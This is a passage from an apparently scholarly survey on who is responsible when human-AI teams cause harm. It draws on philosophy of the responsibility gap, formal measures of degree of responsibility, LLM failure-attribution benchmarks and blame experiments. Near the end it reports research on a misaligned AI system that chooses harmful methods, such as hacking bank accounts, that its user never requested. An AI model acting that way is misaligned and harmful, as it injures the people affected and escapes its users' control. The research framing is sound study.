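Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that these gaps don't depend on machines that learn, because large bureaucracies produced them before AI did. A hospital can do a lot to close the last three gaps by explaining, disclosing and training. A doctor who can't explain how the AI system reached its diagnosis can still explain why she relied on it. The culpability gap is harder to close, because nobody can go back and give a person the knowledge or control they lacked.

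Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, identifies a further gap, between the punishment victims want and the punishment anyone deserves. He starts from psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. As robots cause more of the harm, more victims will look for such a person and find none. Danaher thinks this retribution gap is much harder to close than gaps in liability, because a company can pay compensation without being at fault, but punishment is fitting only for someone who did wrong.

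The wish to punish doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. In a reply to Danaher, summarised by Oimann and Tollon, Steven Kraaijeveld argues that our intuitions about blame won't lead us to the right target. In the clinic, they might well lead us to blame the pharmacist, whose name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone.

### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

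The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon connect his view to Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people are responsible because we hold them responsible, through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Philosophers had mostly assumed the reverse, that we may hold people responsible because capacities such as free choice already make them responsible. Tigard stresses that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible and take several forms. If we can't reasonably resent someone for what a machine did, we may still be able to demand an answer from them.

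Oimann and Tollon describe an objection to this order of explanation. If our practices settle who is responsible, a society that started blaming small children would make them responsible. Strawson's followers reply that an attitude must also be fitting. But whether it is fitting to resent the pharmacist seems to depend on whether the pharmacist could have noticed the wrong weight, so responsibility again depends on the knowledge condition. Oimann and Tollon found no author who shares Strawson's view and also believes the gap exists. Part of the dispute is therefore about what responsibility is, and learning more about AI won't resolve that part.

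Other sceptics accept that some harms have no culprit but doubt that this matters. Kiener counts Peter Königs among them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They would accept AI on similar terms if its failures are as rare as technology allows and both the total risk and the risk to each individual are low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is whether AI can have standards of reasonable care comparable to those engineers have for bridges. That is still in dispute when makers, programmers and users all influence what a system does.

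*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, asks what we would lose if nobody were responsible. Blame helps prevent failures from recurring and affirms the victim's worth, but the chapter argues that other things can do both. A programmer can repair a recruitment program that ignores women's applications even if no one is punished, and a funeral can honour a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

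Neither substitute would help the clinic's patient much. The software worked correctly, so a programmer would have nothing to repair unless somebody decided that the software should check weights. The managers would have to change the quota or the screen, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always escape blame have less reason to take care. A ceremony may express respect, but a family wouldn't learn what happened from it.

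### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

People can lack control at the moment of harm and still be responsible because of something they chose earlier. The Cambridge chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't steer during the seizure but knew that one might happen, and chose to drive. Following a harm back to such a choice is called tracing. The chapter applies the idea to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. They don't know when or where an accident will happen, but they know what kinds of accident are possible.

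This is a good reply to Matthias, because it rejects his assumption that responsibility requires control over the machine's particular actions. Oimann and Tollon report Johannes Himmelreich's related point that a commander who can't control a harm can still control the risk of it.

But knowing about a risk isn't enough for blame. Every driver knows that driving can kill, yet few people would blame a careful driver who hit a cyclist because well-maintained brakes suddenly failed. The epileptic driver seems blameworthy because the risk they took was too great to impose on others. Tracing therefore needs a standard for acceptable risk, which brings back the dispute about reasonable care. The chapter avoids some of this difficulty by counting people as responsible if they are candidates for punishment, whether or not they should be punished.

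Tracing also works most easily when the person who takes the risk knows about it. The chapter calls the user "the most obvious culprit", but the clinic's pharmacist used a system that somebody else had chosen. If we trace the overdose to the choice to deploy the system, we arrive at the hospital. Ezio Di Nucci similarly argues that people who delegate a task remain responsible for it. On his view, a hospital that uses AI to draw lots for scarce treatment is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues object that diagnosis is different, because a doctor who consults an AI system must weigh its judgement against their own, and hasn't already made the decision and handed over the labour.

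Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that autonomous machines can create gaps in control, but not in responsibility. In their view, a harm caused by such a machine is either blameless, in which case there is no blame to assign, or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Control can be missing if someone builds a machine that is riskier than it should be. This distinction is useful because people can fix a lack of control before anyone is hurt. The clinic had such a defect, since no one there could compare the recorded weight with the patient. Whether anyone was at fault for the defect is a separate question that would take an investigation to answer.

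### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He means responsibility in the sense of answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. They needn't have been at fault, so he calls this *strict* moral answerability.

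Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Still, it would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

Kiener then imagines a crash involving a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against crashes. Each is fully answerable, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when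 others share it. Whether we can calculate shares of blame is a separate question. If we add the testers, regulators, interface designers and consultants, dozens of people may be answerable for a single crash.

When many people are responsible for a failure, victims can't realistically question them all, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener regards this problem as more manageable than a responsibility gap, because the responsibility exists and we only need a fair way of using it.

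Kiener's theory partly changes the subject, because Matthias and Sparrow worried mainly about whether anyone deserves blame. Kiener admits that blame might still be missing, but replies that anyone who thinks this matters should explain why we need blame once there is a fair system for making people answer for harm. Parents whose child was killed by a drunk driver could easily explain why, and Kiener allows blame where an inquiry finds fault. His argument is strong on accountability, since in almost any failure of a human-AI team somebody contributed to the harm and had a duty to prevent it, but it does little to close the culpability gap.

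### Taking responsibility

Someone might also close a responsibility gap by volunteering to be held responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for every act in a war, but they think a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what autonomous weapons do. Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for harms their systems cause, even when they aren't to blame, because of their close connection with what they made.

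Lang and colleagues divide responsibility for medical AI that nobody can interpret between hospitals and developers. The hospital and its staff would take responsibility for explaining diagnoses to patients and answering for past harm, and the developers for anticipating errors and preventing them from recurring. None of them would be strictly to blame, but all of them knowingly chose a system whose errors they couldn't foresee or explain. Lang and colleagues say that refusing to take responsibility would be wrong, though not blameworthy.

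One objection is that people can't create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replies that they were already answerable. By stepping forward, they give victims permission to turn to them, which removes the unfairness of singling them out. Lang and colleagues' view seems to support this, because if it would be wrong for a hospital to refuse to answer for an error, it looks as if the hospital had a duty all along.

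Voluntary responsibility can also be abused. An employer could use the pharmacist's contract to make them accept responsibility for every approval. The pharmacist would be volunteering only in name, and couldn't compensate a patient or change the quota anyway. The idea suits generals, companies and hospitals much better, since they can refuse to use a system and can help its victims.

### When the reviewer could not have caught the error

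Oimann and Tollon complain that this debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons and vehicles, and has been conducted in general terms, without examining what a particular system can do. Human review raises more specific questions. An investigator can use Seifert and Hutchins's four detection conditions to apply the abstract conditions of control and knowledge to one person and one error.

A reviewer's access, knowledge and perspective all affect whether they could reasonably have known that an output was wrong. A pharmacist who never sees the patient, doesn't know what the patient weighs and treats the recorded weight as just a number on a form has a good claim to innocent ignorance. Attention affects both knowledge and control, because it matters whether the reviewer chose not to look or had no time to look.

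In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Buddeberg (2026) gives a similar list of what a "human in the loop" needs to take responsibility for a decision that an AI system proposes. The person must know the system well enough, have enough time for a critical review, and be able to understand the proposal and consider its moral and legal aspects. This list has no clear counterpart to perspective, so a pharmacist could meet every requirement and still miss a wrong patient weight that would be obvious to a nurse at the bedside.

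The detection conditions need two additions before they can serve as a test of responsibility. The reviewer must also have a practical way to refuse the output, and a missing condition does not excuse a reviewer who removed it or prevented it from being met. When a condition is missing, we therefore have to ask who caused its absence.

| What stopped the pharmacist preventing the harm | Missing condition | Who could have supplied it |
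|---|---|---|
| The screen left out the patient's weight at earlier visits | Access | Whoever designed or approved the screen |
| Nobody had said that the system copies weights without checking them | Knowledge | The hospital and the vendor |
| The quota allowed three minutes for each draft | Attention | The managers who set the quota |
| The pharmacist was reading football scores | Attention | The pharmacist |
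| Only someone who never met the patient checked the weight | Perspective | Whoever assigned the checks |
| The drug reacted with another medicine in a way unknown to science | Knowledge | Nobody |

The pharmacist has an excuse in every row except the fourth, but everyone has one only in the last. An investigator who looked only at the pharmacist would find five cases in which the pharmacist couldn't have caught the problem, and might report a responsibility gap in each. In four of those five, someone else had arranged the work so that the pharmacist would fail.

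Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a reason for holding that person responsible. They distinguish a chance to prevent harm as it occurs from an earlier chance to take precautions. Their example is an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader and might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader can't check every message without losing the benefit of the agent, but can decide beforehand what it may do and review its work afterwards. In the clinic, the pharmacist had only a poor chance to prevent the harm as it occurred, whereas the managers had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever deploys a system must appoint a competent overseer, that its provider must make it possible to oversee, and that institutions must treat the overseer's time and attention as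 essential.

Matthias's own paper contains the opposing view. He writes that an expert may be unable to supervise a machine "either in principle or for economic reasons", and counts both as grounds for a responsibility gap. But economic limits usually result from somebody's decision. At six minutes a draft, 140 drafts would take 14 hours, so doubling the pharmacist's time would mean paying for one more seven-hour shift. If the managers decided this was too expensive, they controlled whether the check could work.

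Some of these decisions are justified. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in samples from patients in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it sometimes raises false alarms. He points out that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. A health service may be right to use the program when the alternative is no diagnosis, even for a patient who gets a frightening false result. This isn't a responsibility gap, because someone made the decision and can justify it to the patient.

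Even when people cannot "in principle" control a system, they still make choices about it. Matthias describes a system that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow. The owner still decides whether to install it, and engineers can limit what it is able to do. Baum and colleagues conclude that if people can't properly oversee a high-risk system, they should postpone using it. This is a demanding rule that could exclude systems that would save more lives than they take. But even someone who rejects it should agree that someone is responsible for the decision to go ahead.

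So when a reviewer lacks access or time, the fault usually lies in the design of the work, provided that the designer knew or should have known that errors of this kind would occur and could reasonably have provided the missing access or time. Both conditions seem to hold for the clinic. Pennsylvania's hospitals had been reporting confusions between pounds and kilograms for years, and the correct weight might already have been in the patient's file.

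Whether the managers are to blame depends largely on whether they should have known that no one was checking the weights. Michael Zimmerman would blame them only if their ignorance resulted from something they knew was wrong. If they believed the vendor's assurance that the system checked weights, while the vendor believed that hospitals did, then on his view everyone might be innocent, and no one responsible at this level either. Those who blame the forgetful babysitter will say that a hospital has a duty to ask who checks the weights when it adopts a dosing system, and that failing to ask is a fault. The second view seems more plausible for institutions, because a hospital, unlike a person who forgets for a moment, has months to prepare, staff whose job is safety, and other hospitals' reports to learn from.

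### The cases that remain

Missing records can hide who is responsible for a failure, but they don't create a responsibility gap. But in some cases nobody is responsible, even when the records are perfect. The Cambridge chapter, though sceptical, accepts that a gap may exist where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, as with the unknown drug reaction in the table. Lang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a radiologist correctly suspects that a tumour is malignant, while an AI system with a better track record is highly confident that it is benign. The radiologist defers to the system and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

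The radiologist had access to the scan, the relevant knowledge, time to look and a different perspective from the system's. These detection conditions explain how someone notices a discrepancy, but not how to decide which side is wrong. Whether anyone was at fault depends on how often the system is right when the two disagree. Suppose the radiologist suspects cancer where the system finds none, and a biopsy seriously harms one patient in 50. If the system is right in 199 of every 200 such cases, a biopsy for all 200 patients would harm four of them to find one cancer. Deferring to the system is then reasonable, and no one is at fault for the death of the patient whose cancer is missed. If the system is right only four times in five, deferring would miss 40 cancers among the 200, and a hospital that encouraged its doctors to defer would be seriously at fault.

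Even in the blameless version, Kiener's theory implies that the radiologist and the hospital owe the family an explanation. No one deserves blame for the death, but the same is true of many deaths in medicine that don't involve AI.

These cases are also less common than the word "unpredictable" suggests, because people can often foresee a kind of error without foreseeing the specific instance. Lang and colleagues hold that clinicians aren't responsible for an uninterpretable system's outputs but are responsible for choosing to depend on it. After a new kind of error, engineers may never discover why the system misread a particular scan, so they may be unable to guarantee that it won't happen again. But the hospital can stop using the system for scans like that one or require a second opinion. If it does neither and another patient is harmed in the same way, it can no longer claim that nobody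 could have foreseen the harm.

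## Can each participant's share in a failure be calculated?

Kiener holds that everyone who contributed to a crash can be fully answerable for it, and sets aside whether anyone could work out each contributor's share of the blame. Computer scientists have tried to calculate these shares with formulas, theorems about decision procedures, and programs that search a log for the step that went wrong.

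### Degree of responsibility

When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote decides the result, since the candidate would also have won by 10 to 1. Yet it would be odd to conclude that none of the voters caused the victory. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases by giving each participant a degree of responsibility:

1 / (k + 1)

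Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on this participant. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have had to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one more switch could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the result was 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority could have reversed it alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0, because they did not help cause the victory.

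Suppose a pharmacist and then a nurse miss a wrong dose. Each scores 1, because either one could have prevented the overdose by catching the error. If the hospital adds a third reviewer who also misses it, all three score 1. These scores are therefore not shares in the usual sense, because they need not add up to 1 and a person's score does not fall when a colleague also fails.

The result is different when two sources supply the same wrong figure and either alone would have caused the error. Suppose two departments each send the AI system a weight of 154 kilograms, and it uses the higher of the two. If one department had sent the correct 70, the system would still have used 154. The outcome would depend on one department only if the other had sent the correct weight, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. But if the software stops an order whenever the two weights disagree, a correct figure from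 either department would have prevented the overdose, and each scores 1. The scores change with the software's rule, even though the departments did the same thing in both cases.

The score can also depend on how an analyst describes the events. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy scores 0, although his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy scores 1 if the analyst allows for the possibility that Billy misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that out because his aim was perfect. A clerk who enters a wrong weight just before a colleague would have entered the same one is in the same position as Suzy.

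Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. It is useful for designing work because it can apply to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a bedside scale is the only thing that stops a wrong weight from reaching a patient, it scores 1 for the patient's safety, and its failure alone would be enough to cause harm. If a second check would also have caught the error, each scores 1/2. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain events, reports that Gerstenberg and Lagnado found the score predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than two rival models did.

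### What the score leaves out

The calculation leaves out duty. A pharmacist who was reading football results gets the same score of 1 as a pharmacist who had three minutes for each draft. The managers' quota is scored only if the analyst includes it, and then it gets 1 if a longer check would have caught the error. The patient would also score 1, which is the same problem Hanson's argument had.

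The size of a contribution doesn't affect a participant's score either. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a score of 1/2, but by their own definition each should score 1, because the porch would have survived if either load had been missing. Weighting contributions by size, as they suggest, would still give both people 1. The scores would be 0.9 and 0.1 only if each load could have broken the porch by itself.

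Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately, using a degree of blame. This is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the pharmacist thought that one draft in a thousand contained a wrong weight that the nurse would miss, approving a draft would carry a degree of blame of 0.001. If the pharmacist had just seen a weight of 70 kilograms in the patient's file, the degree of blame would be close to 1.

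A lawyer might ask instead what the person should have known. Chockler and Halpern's example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without realising it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 given what the doctor knew, but high given what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and measuring the patient's blood pressure. The formula gives a number for either state of knowledge but doesn't determine which one to use, and Zimmerman and his opponents disagreed about that.

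Courts also have reasons not to divide a loss according to such scores. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a $100 bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either rock alone would have broken the bottle, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The doctrine protects the victim from the risk that one wrongdoer can't pay.

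### Gaps and diffusion in a sequence of decisions

A hospital might want to arrange its work so that exactly one person is responsible whenever something goes wrong. Jiang and Naumov (2025) studied when this is possible in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They consider procedures in which each person acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what everyone before them did. They count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if, when their turn came, they could have guaranteed a good one whatever anyone did afterwards.

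On this definition, a responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which nobody is responsible, and diffusion of responsibility is one for which two or more people are. Both terms concern only who had the power to prevent the outcome, so this kind of gap is narrower than the one philosophers debate.

Suppose a pharmacist decides first and a nurse second, and a drug reaches the patient only if both approve it. The table lists every possible sequence of decisions, once for a dose that would harm the patient and once for a dose the patient urgently needs.

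| Pharmacist | Nurse | If the dose is harmful | If the patient needs the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Gives it | Harm; both are responsible (diffusion) | No harm |
| Approves | Withholds it | No harm | Harm; the nurse is responsible |
| Refuses | Has nothing to give | No harm | Harm; nobody is responsible (gap) |

If the dose is harmful, both the pharmacist and the nurse are responsible, because the pharmacist could have guaranteed safety by refusing it and the nurse by withholding it. If the patient needs the dose, a pharmacist who refuses it is not responsible, because approving it would not have guaranteed treatment, since the nurse might still have withheld the drug. This verdict is strange, because the refusal made the harm certain. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that, in another sense of "responsible", someone who makes an outcome certain is responsible for it. They discuss a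 real procedure of the same kind, used in many American states, in which a prisoner is spared execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree.

Changing the order in which people choose can remove these problems. In another of the paper's examples, a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men will be disqualified unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so a disqualification leaves a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, either man could match her, and both men are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

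Jiang and Naumov prove which procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion. Whenever such a procedure reaches a person who can guarantee a good outcome, that person's action must settle the result so that nobody can change it later. If it never reaches such a person, the outcome must be good.

The hospital could meet this condition for harmful doses by making the pharmacist's approval binding on the nurse. Only the pharmacist would then be responsible for an overdose, but the nurse's check would be lost. If two independent checks each miss a fifth of wrong doses, removing one lets five times as many through. The hospital could instead treat the pharmacist's view as advice and let the nurse decide alone, which keeps some of the benefit of a second check but removes the pharmacist's power to stop a dose. Diffusion seems worth accepting here, because two people who can each stop a dose are safer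 than one.

The results are stricter when researchers ask who is responsible for every outcome, good or bad. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone can see the earlier steps has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, every path reaches a point where one person can secure either answer. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a step-by-step procedure without diffusion of responsibility must also be an elected dictatorship. If only two people take part, one of them must be able to dictate the result from the start.

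The assumption that everyone knows what has happened so far doesn't hold in the clinic. Naumov and Tao illustrate the problem with Bob, who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have avoided the short straw, but it seems wrong to blame him when he couldn't tell the straws apart. The definition therefore also needs a condition on what the person knew. The pharmacist likewise had no particular reason to refuse this draft.

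A designer can check a small procedure for gaps with a table, but each added yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths. Jiang and Naumov prove that, for procedures described by a compact formula, the general problem is at least as hard as well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some human-AI teams no acceptable division of responsibility exists at all. They divide responsibility among people and AI agents alike, and require four things of the division:

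- *Attributability.* Only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
- *Foreseeability.* Nobody's share exceeds the probability of that kind of outcome, given what they knew and what they chose to do.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one share reaches a minimum size.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 1.

Their theorem concerns teams in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor's corrections may change what a diagnostic system recommends next. They assume that each AI agent acts partly as its supervisor would wish and partly on its own policy and private information. They also assume that every loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that a participant can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if their actions affect it.

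They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve and the share of its beliefs that its supervisor can't predict. Let a be the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop. The theorem is that no division can meet all four requirements if

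a > 1 − 1/n

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − a, so no participant's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − a, and n participants' shares can't total more than n(1 − a). For a doctor and two AI agents, that total falls below 1 once a exceeds about 0.667. If a is 0.7, each share is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

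It is hard to say whether any real team meets these conditions. The clinic doesn't, because the theorem applies only to loops and the weight passes in one direction, from the record to the patient. The X-ray team had loops, but Tibebu and Shemtaga give no measurements of *a* for real teams. In their two worked examples with loops, *a* is 0.175 for a hospital's decision-support system and 0.621 for a financial trading team. Both values are below the threshold, but they rest on figures made up for illustration. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated teams, but acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent with itself. A trading team whose members provoke one another into ever larger errors would break the assumption that loops settle down, yet a regulator might worry most about that kind of team.

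The limit on foresight is also wrong as a general rule. Suppose a is 0.7 and the loop will either cause a harm or not. Under the rule, nobody could give either possibility a probability above 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who can't predict an AI agent's individual actions may still know that it fails nine times in ten. In an appendix calculation, Tibebu and Shemtaga account for how common an outcome is, but they leave this out of the limit they use to prove the theorem.

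The four requirements can conflict even without AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The man knew the chance of a death was one in six, so the foreseeability requirement limits his share of the responsibility to one-sixth. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths would belong to nobody. But the man is plainly to blame for the death because he took a one-in-six risk with someone's life, and the odds don't limit his blame.

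The completeness requirement is also doubtful, because it rules out pure accidents, such as the loss of Matthias's Mars vehicle. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that any human-AI team is beyond accountability. It does show that if each person's share is limited by what that person could foresee, the shares might not add up to the whole.

### Searching a log for the decisive step

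All these calculations assume that an investigator knows what each participant did, but finding that out from a long log can take a lot of work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this work. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made its "decisive error", the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

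In Chockler and Halpern's terms, every decisive error scores 1, and choosing the earliest is just a convention. In the clinic, that convention would always select the wrong entry in the record and never the pharmacist's approval, even if the pharmacist had been careless. It would never select the quota, because the quota isn't a step in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also distinguishes the step whose correction would have avoided a failure from the earliest step at which the work went off course, and says the two may not always coincide.

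The experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or 27 minutes on each, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before they discussed them. The language models did much worse, naming the right agent in at most 53.5 per cent of failures and the right step in at most 14.2 per cent. On the one hand-designed system, which produced long logs, the best method found the right step in less than 9 per cent of failures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a better method for finding the step on the same benchmark, but all the methods it compares are still much better at naming the agent than at finding the step.

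Other results from 2026 are far higher, but only on some kinds of failure. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program on labelled failures to compare the wording of log entries and pick the one most likely to contain the decisive error. On 6,257 failures from a benchmark called Who&When Pro, it found the exact step 90.86 per cent of the time and got the agent, step and type of error all correct 77.47 per cent of the time. On 218 naturally occurring failures from a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it found the exact step 27.06 per cent of the time, compared with 18.81 and 11.01 per cent for two rival programs.

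According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro created its failures artificially, by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore much more certain than if an expert had judged it. But an inserted error may also be easier to recognise, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that can reveal the answer without any comparison between steps. The logs are also shorter, with about 6 entries each, compared with 27 for the natural failures. Natural failures may have more than one cause, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests models against the combined judgements of several annotators.

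An investigator could use a program like Duan's to decide where to start reading a log. It would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone, since it picked the wrong step in nearly three-quarters of the natural failures. The strongest current language models might do better, because Duan and colleagues compared their program only with three older open models. The audit of the X-ray team used a more capable model and traced errors more reliably, but its task was easier because it covered only errors that someone on the team had already corrected.

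## Whom do people blame when an AI-assisted team fails?

Most people who judge a failure never see its log and decide who was at fault from a short account given by a news report, an employer or a lawyer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish predicted that when a machine is involved, they will tend to blame the person closest to it. Researchers have since tested how people assign blame in several kinds of human-AI team.

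### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, while the technology appears sound. The title refers to the front of a car, which protects the driver by crumpling to absorb the force of a crash. Elish argues that automated systems can reverse this arrangement, so that the human protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

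The idea grew out of aviation. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of the autopilot and cruise control and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation replaced human action. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it, although the autopilot usually controls the plane for far longer than the pilot does. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. An autopilot that does so has met its standard even if the handover goes badly, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

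Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot pulled the nose up and kept it up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could tell from the control sticks what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the cockpit's feedback, and the crew's training and responses among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots' role. Airbus knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

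Elish also discusses a case in which the press blamed the computer instead of its operators. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when a failure attracts publicity before anyone has investigated it. They are also more likely when the operator had some sign of trouble and the equipment worked as designed.

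Elish's examples illustrate the idea but can't show how common it is. If she is right, people would be expected to hold a person more responsible when they work with a machine than with a colleague. Blaming the operator would also reduce the blame placed on whoever built or bought the machine. Experiments can test both predictions. Elish also argues that the blame is misplaced, but surveys of opinion can't settle that moral claim.

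### A colleague or a machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online experiments with 1,801 people. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either a second employee or an AI system. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants did not learn which member had caused it. They rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100, with higher scores assigning more to the human and less to the partner.

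| Experiment | Person judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | An employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, filing error | An employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | The participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
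| 4 | Someone called Jo | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The gap appeared every time, even when people judged themselves, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived autonomy. People think of an AI system as bound by its instructions, so the human looks like the one who could have acted differently. In the second experiment, participants rated how independently each member had acted. They rated the human as more independent than the AI system, and this difference accounted statistically for 5.3 points of an average gap of 12.2. However, they rated independence after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their earlier answer.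 Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI system didn't make participants feel less worthy than working with a colleague did. Participants credited the AI system with less of a mind, but this didn't predict how much responsibility they gave it.

Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the serious-harm story, answers about the AI team varied about twice as much as answers about the human team, which clustered near the middle. Some participants therefore moved far towards blaming the human, and others probably moved towards blaming the machine.

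The experiments covered one industry, used imaginary cases and were not preregistered, meaning the researchers didn't publish their analysis plan in advance. The scale also let participants assign responsibility only to the employee or the AI system, not to the bank's managers or the software's developer. A participant who thought an AI system couldn't be responsible therefore had to give its share to the employee.

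### When the AI system chooses the harm

A person can misuse an AI system by telling it to do something harmful. A misaligned system can instead choose harmful goals or methods that its user never asked for. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments on how British and American participants judge both kinds of case. In every scenario, someone stole money by hacking accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated the person and the AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both.

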